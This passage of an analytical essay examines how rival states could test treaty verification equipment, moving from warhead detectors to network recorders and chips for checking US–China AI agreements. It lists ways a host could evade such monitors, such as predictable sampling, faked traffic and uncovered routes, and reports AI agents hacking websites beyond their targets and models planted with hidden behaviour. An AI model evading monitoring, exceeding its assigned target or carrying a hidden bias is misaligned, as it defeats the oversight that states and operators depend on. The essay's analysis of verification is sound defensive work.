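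Other results are more favourable. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) simulated inspections by pairs and found that a suitable estimator works well when its assumptions hold. The estimator also led to better decisions than never inspecting twice. But researchers can make the assumptions true in a simulation, and those assumptions did not hold for the NASA documents. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used documents from a student project, whose defects nobody had planted. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped to show whether another inspection was worthwhile.

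Few people have used capture-recapture outside research. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that most of the software work had gone into evaluating the method and that practical experience was lacking. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects it for fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs until it crashes) because the searches are not independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw.

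Two rival states could also disagree about which entries describe the same flaw, and both would have an interest in the answer. In the first example, if a state persuades the referee that one more pair of entries describes a single flaw, the number in common rises from 6 to 7 and the estimate falls from 20 to 17.

The formula also gives no estimate when both teams report no flaws, which is when readers most need one, because it then divides zero by zero. The teams could include trivial flaws to raise their counts, but those are probably easier to find than a hidden switch. It is therefore safer to treat a large gap between the estimate and the number found as a reason to keep searching than to treat a small gap as a reason to stop.

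### Sealed lists opened together

The overlap estimate works better if neither team sees the other's list, and the states can arrange this without trusting a third party. Each team adds a long random number to its written findings and runs the whole document through a public formula that produces a short cryptographic fingerprint. Changing even one letter would change the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the document from it. The random number stops the rival from guessing likely lists and checking them against the fingerprint.

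Both teams submit their fingerprints by a set date, then reveal their lists and random numbers. Each state recalculates the other's fingerprint from these, and if it matches, the rival hasn't changed its list since the deadline.

Sealed lists stop one team from copying the other. Otherwise, a lazy second team could copy 10 of the first team's 12 flaws and add nothing. The estimated total would then be 12 × 10 ÷ 10 = 12, as if the teams had found every flaw. Sealing also stops a state from claiming that it already knew about a flaw its rival has just revealed, or from removing flaws from its list once it sees that its rival missed them. A state could still remove those flaws if its spies had read the rival's list before the lists were sealed.

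Each state should lodge only one fingerprint of its list of flaws. Otherwise it could lodge fingerprints of two lists, one with a certain flaw and one without, and reveal whichever suits it. Each entry should contain enough detail for the rival to repeat the attack, because "a weakness in the timing software" could later cover almost any flaw. The fingerprint can't prevent a state from refusing to open its list after seeing its rival's, but everyone will see the refusal.

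Sealed lists can't reveal a flaw that a state never listed. A government that expects, on the earlier calculation, to gain from silence will leave the flaw out. If the rival discovers it years later, the list will prove that the state didn't report the flaw, but not that the state knew about it.

### Tests that each side can rerun

Some tests produce results that a rival can reproduce independently. The simplest is to compare a suspect unit with a trusted one. Brotz describes an exact version for software, in which the inspecting side compares the program on the equipment with a trusted copy, and even one differing bit counts as a failure. This leaves little doubt about the program, but a host could tamper with something else. Comparing how the units behave on the same inputs covers more of the equipment.

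In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this with a gamma-ray detector, comparing one unit before and after tampering instead of two units side by side. In their plan, the inspecting side runs the detector at many randomly chosen settings, records the readings and keeps the settings secret. It then hands the unit to the host for certification. When the unit comes back, the inspecting side repeats the same settings and compares the results.

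Radioactive decay is random, so two readings differ even without tampering. Vavrek and colleagues scored each pair of readings so that a value near 1 meant the readings differed only by chance, and they raised an alarm if the score was well above 1. They tried two attacks, both of which altered a shared software library and left the measurement program unchanged.

- In the first attack, the host removes 10% of a warhead's nuclear material and hides code that duplicates 10% of the detected gamma rays between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The random settings included the unit's clock, so some repeat readings fell within that hour. Of 100 readings, 38 raised an alarm. The untampered unit raised none.
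- In the second attack, the code compares the total count with the expected figure and adds or drops gamma rays to make up the difference. Some of the random settings changed the total, which made the code react. This time 70 of 100 readings raised an alarm. One reading on the untampered unit also did, probably because the detector had just started up.

Vavrek and colleagues designed both these attacks and the test, and they describe the attacks as relatively simple. They warn that a more advanced attack could activate only when the detector recognises weapons material. Their caesium-137 test source would never trigger such an attack, so the inspecting side might need standard samples of uranium or plutonium. They compare this kind of trigger to the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during official tests.

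Information barriers weaken the method. In the experiment, each reading gave counts in 1,024 energy channels. The green-light box shows only a lamp, and a 10% change in the count would change the lamp's colour only if the reading was already close to the threshold. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method's use with barriers.

They also plan to repeat the readings after the host has returned the unit, which Tolk's rule forbids if the unit has measured something secret. They mention that the inspecting side could instead repeat the readings before the real measurement, but it would then have to guard the unit until that measurement.

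Two states that each hold a copy could run the agreed inputs on their own units and publish the readings for comparison, so the host would not have to return a unit that had measured a real warhead. However, two detectors never behave exactly alike. Even with one detector and only a few hours between runs, Vavrek and colleagues had to double the alarm threshold for the second attack, probably because the detector's response had drifted. Two separate units would probably need a higher threshold still, and a careful host could hide a small change below it. The comparison would also miss any design flaw that both copies share.

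### Rewards, lots and a common fund

The remaining procedures change what testers gain by searching and reporting. Software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and DARPA says the rewards range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, reports that severe flaws earn higher rewards than other flaws and are more often found by more than one person. The higher pay may attract more searchers, or severe flaws may be easier to notice.

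Rewards for finding flaws in a treaty device should depend on how much damage each flaw could do, because paying for each finding would encourage teams to pad their reports with trivial ones. Such rewards would make a laboratory's staff search harder, but they wouldn't do much about withholding, because the government decides what to disclose. On the scale of the earlier calculation, a government that received a reward of 1 for reporting a flaw would withhold it only if the chance of rediscovery was below 0.2, instead of 0.4. A payment that large is hard to imagine for a flaw that could hide warheads or reveal their design.

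Choosing testers at random stops a government from picking a friendly team. The states can draw fairly with the same fingerprints they use for sealed lists. Suppose there are six teams, numbered 0 to 5. Each state secretly picks a number and seals it, and then both reveal their numbers. They add the two numbers and divide by six, and the remainder is the chosen team's number. If the numbers are 4 and 5, the sum is 9, the remainder is 3, and team 3 does the work. Neither state can steer the result alone, but either can weaken the pool beforehand by rejecting the teams it fears.

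Paying testers from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, protects them from losing money over an unwelcome report. But neither this nor choosing them by lot helps much if they answer to a government that wants to keep their findings secret.

### Matching procedures to failures

| Procedure | Weak effort | Withholding | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Measure the search directly | Help if the team can't tell them from real flaws | Help if the rival plants some of them |
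| Overlap estimate | Exposes a gap unless both teams share blind spots | Exposes a gap if neither team sees the other's list | Helps, because the rival runs one of the searches |
| Sealed lists | Stop a lazy team from copying | Stop trimming after the rival's list is known | Settle who reported what by the deadline |
| Comparison tests | Little effect | Little effect | Let the rival check for tampering itself |
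| Rewards | Encourage a longer search | Help only if the reward outweighs the flaw's value | Little effect |
| Testers chosen by lot | Keep out hand-picked gentle teams | Little effect | Help if the rival accepts the pool |
| Common fund | Removes the fear of losing pay | Little effect | Helps somewhat |

Withholding is the hardest failure to address, because the state that hides a flaw also controls the evidence that it found one. But two of the procedures together can sometimes reveal what each would miss alone. In the earlier example, the second team withheld 3 of the 4 flaws that only it had found, which lowered the overlap estimate from 20 to 14. The first team had found 6 of the 7 flaws that the second team still reported, so its search rate appeared to be 86%.

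Suppose a referee had also planted 10 flaws and the first team had found 6 of them. Its detection rate would then be about 60%, and its 12 real flaws would suggest a total of 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The mismatch between 60% and 86% would suggest that the second list may be missing flaws that the first team also missed. This evidence is weak because there are so few planted flaws, and two teams with the same training could produce a similar mismatch without withholding anything. The mismatch would therefore justify asking the second team's government for another search, but not accusing it of bad faith.

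## Who could test tools for verifying AI agreements

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI, but researchers have begun to work out how the two could verify one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a modest example, in which each state would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was about to build.

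A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for months, so they need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what a known data centre is being used for, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or process data for an intelligence agency.

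### Recorders, chips and shared computing sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, compares the main tools. One is a recorder on the data centre's network, which could copy some of the data that chips constantly exchange when they train a model together. The copied traffic should prove that the data centre did the work it declared and no other large job. Engineers would struggle to attach a recorder between individual chips, where the connections are extremely fast and often proprietary. Attaching one between servers is easier but reveals less. In either place, nobody yet knows how to reliably work out from the traffic which program the chips ran.

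The chips could also record their own work by signing a certificate of the code and data they used. A limited version already exists as open-source software. This would give the most direct view of the work, but chip makers tend to put speed before security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

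Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, avoid that problem. They should show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site did, but they are imprecise. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, the host could hide up to 360,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for 15 days.

A shared computing site would be a small data centre that both states guard. The inspecting side would supply the machines, and the host would control what information leaves the building. The inspecting side would rerun random pieces of the declared training to check whether the results matched. A host could try to cheat by joining records from different training runs. If one of 1,000 pieces contained a false join, rerunning 50 would catch it 5% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest also running every piece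 through a test that needs little computing, but researchers have done few experiments on such defences.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research. One of their more hopeful examples was a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They thought engineers could probably design and test a version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware.

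### What the papers say about attackers

Baker and colleagues recommend red-teaming but say little about who should do it. They suggest companies, intelligence agencies or an international contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, and they leave aside which organisations should carry out the verification itself. Intelligence agencies probably have the best attackers, but they also have the most to gain from keeping a flaw secret. China might well doubt the result of a contest judged by an American agency.

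They would also bring in the best attackers only after development and pilot programmes, because their time is limited. That makes sense if the early designs are poor, but it risks bringing outsiders in too late, as Johnston and Warner warned.

Daley is more specific. He wants testers to agree on the threats beforehand, disclose their funding, have others repeat the work and report how uncertain their results are. For sensitive tests, he proposes a panel whose members have security clearances or the trust of both states. The panel would publish its conclusions but keep its methods secret. A state with no one on the panel would have to accept a finding of no flaws without seeing how the panel tested, and Daley accepts that the idea fails if the states don't trust the panel. He doesn't say who should be on it, but he suggests starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

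Some proposals would place the people who build verification tools close to the work those tools would check. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the American government taking control of efforts to build AI that matches people at every mental task. She recommends that the project have its own verification team, which would also work with other countries on standards. The team would have excellent access to chips and models, but a rival would have good reason to want someone else to attack the team's tools.

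### A sealed recorder on the network

Suppose the two states agree to put a sealed recorder on the cables between servers. It copies a sample of the traffic, which the inspecting side analyses on machines that both states guard. The host learns what the recorder collects, and the inspecting side is told only whether the traffic matches the declared work.

The recorder can't store everything, so it has to sample. At 100 gigabytes a second, roughly the rate Baker and colleagues give for this kind of connection, one recorder would receive about 8.6 million gigabytes a day. If it kept one message in 1,000 at random, a secret job that sent 1,000 messages would have a 37% chance of leaving no trace. A job that sent 10,000 would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance, and a large training run would send far more than that. But a host that could predict which messages the recorder would keep could hide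 a job of any size.

| Possible flaw | Type | What a tester needs to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data can travel by a route that the recorder doesn't cover | Hiding | Access to the building and its wiring |
| The host can predict which messages the recorder keeps | Hiding | The design and a spare copy |
| The chips encrypt their traffic, so the recorder can't read it | Hiding | Knowledge of the chips and their settings |
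| The analysis accepts traffic that the host has faked | Hiding | Skill in AI training, and many chips |
| The recorder stores or sends more than the states agreed | Leak | A spare copy and laboratory equipment |
| A long series of verdicts reveals the pace of the host's work | Leak | Knowledge of what else the rival can see |

A tester can look for most of these flaws without seeing any secrets. Anyone with enough chips can train an ordinary model, and its traffic should look broadly like a secret model's. The Trilateral Initiative's team had no such substitute, because the best test material for its plutonium detector was the secret stock itself. The traffic wouldn't match perfectly, since a company with a new training method may produce unusual traffic. A realistic test might also need thousands of chips.

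In other ways the recorder is harder to test than a warhead detector. A host knows its own warheads best, but American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design many of the leading AI chips, wherever they are used. China would therefore have to worry that American companies had built a way around the recorder into the chips in an American data centre, and that any Nvidia chips in its own data centres were helping inspectors to spy.

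China can reduce its worry as a host by using its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American inspectors would then have the same worry that China has about American data centres, because they would face unfamiliar chips made by the host's industry.

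The secrets are also different. A warhead design belongs to a government, but a model's weights usually belong to a company, which may have to protect them from other companies as well as from a foreign state. The same building may also hold customers' data and military work. Daley points out that a monitor could learn how quickly the state can put its computing power to use in a crisis. So the host would need to satisfy several owners of secrets before certifying the recorder, and they might disagree about what counts as a serious leak.

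Finally, the equipment keeps changing. Nvidia sold an estimated 1.5 million to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, and by November 2026 their successor, the H200, was already second-tier. Each state might have taken 18 months to examine the IAEA's plutonium equipment. If a recorder took that long to approve and data centres replaced their main chips every two years, it would be up to date for only six months. A recorder on the cables between servers should be less affected than one inside a chip, because these connections use more open specifications, but it would probably still need a new round of attacks whenever the chips changed.

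### The recorder and each kind of team

American laboratories could ask the chips' designers about features that no public document mentions. Chinese laboratories would lack that help and might also lack the chips. In November 2026, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. That month the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. China would therefore struggle to test a recorder beside the newest American chips, the ones it would most want to inspect. If a strong Chinese team could examine only half of the system and found nothing wrong, there would still be a 38% chance of a serious flaw under the earlier assumptions.

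Each government would still decide what to do with the flaws its laboratories found. The incentives are less balanced than in the earlier example, because one state may have more valuable AI secrets than the other. Suppose the state with more valuable secrets has the earlier values for a leak flaw, *V* = 2 and *L* = 5. It should then report the flaw if its rival has more than a 40% chance of finding it. If the other state's values are reversed, with *V* = 5 and *L* = 2, it does better by staying silent even if its rival is certain to find the flaw, because it still gains 5 − 2 = 3. The state with more valuable secrets should therefore put little faith in the other's reports about leaks and should search hard for itself.

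A joint team would suit some of this work well. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, open design, and perhaps develop it together. The team could attack spare copies while the chips trained a model that neither state minded the other seeing. American and Russian laboratories could share much less when they worked together on warheads in the 1990s.

Yet engineers might hold back even more than they would with a plutonium detector. A trick that fools a plutonium detector has few other uses, but a way to subvert network equipment is useful for spying on banks, ministries and armies. American and Chinese engineers would be equally reluctant to show each other such a method. The companies would also object, since Chinese chip designers compete with Nvidia. The joint team might also need an exemption from American rules before its Chinese members could use the newest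 chips.

A neutral team looks more promising here than it did for warheads. Many people outside the two states know how to attack computer hardware, and the team could use non-secret models to make the tests realistic. Neutral testers could look for hidden transmitters, predictable sampling and faults in the analysis. They would be worse at judging what a rival might infer from the verdicts, because that depends on what the rival has already learned from its satellites and spies. The host's intelligence agencies would have to make that judgment.

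Tampering would also be easier to catch than it was with six warhead detectors, because there would be far more recorders. Baker and colleagues think a full system might need a device for every AI chip, which could mean millions. A host that wanted to hide a large job would have to rig many of them. If 1% were rigged, an inspector who dismantled about 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the earlier calculation. As before, random sampling doesn't help against a flaw in the design that all the devices share.

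### The testers who exist now

University researchers have a strong public record of breaking secure hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had defeated every hardware security module (a component that protects a system's secret keys) they got hold of. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. University teams often work on public research grants, and they need no one's permission to attack a product on sale. But they couldn't get hold of a sealed treaty recorder unless the states gave them copies.

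Commercial test firms issue certificates like the one Intel's component had. The manufacturer usually supplies the device and pays for the testing, much as Gujarat's factories paid for their own audits. The student's success shows that a determined outsider can find flaws in a certified device, though it doesn't prove that the certifiers were lenient, since they may never have thought of the attack. For a treaty recorder, both states could choose the firm by lot and pay it from a common fund.

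Experts told Baker and colleagues that chipmakers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their chips. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware flaws it counted for 2024, and Nvidia said it had no programme to reward outsiders who report flaws. Companies that do offer rewards rarely pay more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. Outsiders therefore have little reason to spend a year on one chip. They seem more willing to attack open designs. One laboratory reportedly did about 90% of its red-teaming on open-source hardware, which is easier to study and whose makers respond better to criticism.

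Other organisations specialise in testing AI models. The British government runs and funds the AI Security Institute, and METR is an American non-profit that measures what models can do on their own. Both depend largely on AI companies for access to unreleased models. They would be useful for attacking the analysis behind the recorder because they know what a plausible training run looks like. Someone else would have to take the hardware apart.

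Beijing would probably regard the British institute as part of the American camp. China would need to believe that the institute would report a flaw that helped the United States. Experts from Germany and Japan, both American allies, resisted the NSA's ciphers, but they were refusing to approve an American product. That is not evidence that an ally would report such a flaw. A team with British and Chinese members, or one from a country that both the United States and China trust, would have a better chance of acceptance.

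An auditor admitted to an AI company's offices could see more than any of these groups, but the company can withdraw that access and may also pay the auditor. Such an auditor would help the company's own government or the public check the company. A rival state would learn little from a clean report unless it had some say in choosing the auditor and could see how the work was done. An auditor from a Chinese institution would solve that problem for Beijing, but an American company would be unlikely to give one access to its models.

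### AI models as attackers

AI models could do some of this testing, since language models were finding flaws in open-source software by April 2026. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that by November the American company OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. AsiaOne reports that Bessent claims people are also using Chinese models in cyberattacks.

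These cases involve websites and ordinary software, so they are weak evidence that a model could find a switch hidden in a recorder's circuits. They are better evidence about the recorder's software, especially if the states publish the code. Either state could then have a model read every line and repeat the search whenever a better model came out.

American officials believe their companies' models are the best. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that President Trump is confident the United States is ahead. If it is ahead, the gap affects which flaws each state reports.

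Suppose American models would find 80% of the flaws in the recorder and Chinese models only 30%, and a particular hiding flaw has the same values for both states as before, a gain of 2 and a loss of 5. An American official who keeps the flaw secret can expect to gain 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, and so has a reason to stay silent. A Chinese official who does the same can expect to lose 2 (2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2), and should report the flaw. The Americans would lose their reason for silence once Chinese models could find more than 40% of the flaws. A lead in AI may therefore make a state better at finding flaws but less trustworthy about reporting them.

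China could not simply borrow the stronger model either. Baker and colleagues warn that someone can use training data to plant hidden behaviour in a model, so an American model might work well in general but overlook one particular flaw. If China used the model through the company's servers, the company could also see what the Chinese testers were investigating. Testing the model on planted flaws would help measure how well it searched, but could not show that it would report every kind of flaw.

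An AI agent may also go beyond the target its operators set. If an American agent testing a recorder broke into the Chinese data centre around it, the Chinese would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. *The Straits Times* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other after such an incident. Testing spare copies on a network with no outside connection would be safer, but the agents could not then look for routes around the recorder in a real building.

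AI may be most useful to the two states for producing mathematical proofs. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires, and a separate, simple program can check the proof. Each state could run its own checker, so neither would need to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. A rival can't do this with an ordinary report that testers found no flaws. Baker and colleagues note that formal verification takes a lot of labour and is hard to apply to complex systems, but that progress in AI could make it cheaper.

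A proof would not rule out a component that someone swapped in the factory or a flaw in the specification, such as a rule that makes the sampling predictable. The recorder's software would also have to be small enough to prove completely, which favours the simple designs that both states want anyway.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Joint or neutral testing would need the consent of both governments, which have only just started to discuss AI regularly. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater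 Cooperation On AI* (2026). The published terms provide for an exchange of views and don't mention verification.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of the AI talks in September and that the next was due on 27 November. Officials prepared it through the two countries' channel for trade talks. Economic officials have so far run the AI talks, whereas weapons scientists joined the Geneva talks on measuring nuclear tests in 1987.

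The agenda came closest to the subject of testing in a speech Bessent gave on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such exchanges would concern the models, not equipment for checking an agreement, but they could bring together some of the people who would have to test that equipment.

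Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

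TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The recorders, sensors and shared sites would probably be of little use for this, because they are meant to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and a military system could decide to launch an operation with far less computing. An inspector would need to see how a commander gives orders, a secret neither army is likely to share.

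According to The Straits Times, Chan said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Testing could still start, because the separate national exercises that Daley suggests need no treaty. Each state could build a recorder from a published design, attack it while its own chips trained a non-secret model, and exchange the results. The United States could also offer Chinese testers time on its newest chips, but the Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction with the rules it issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting.
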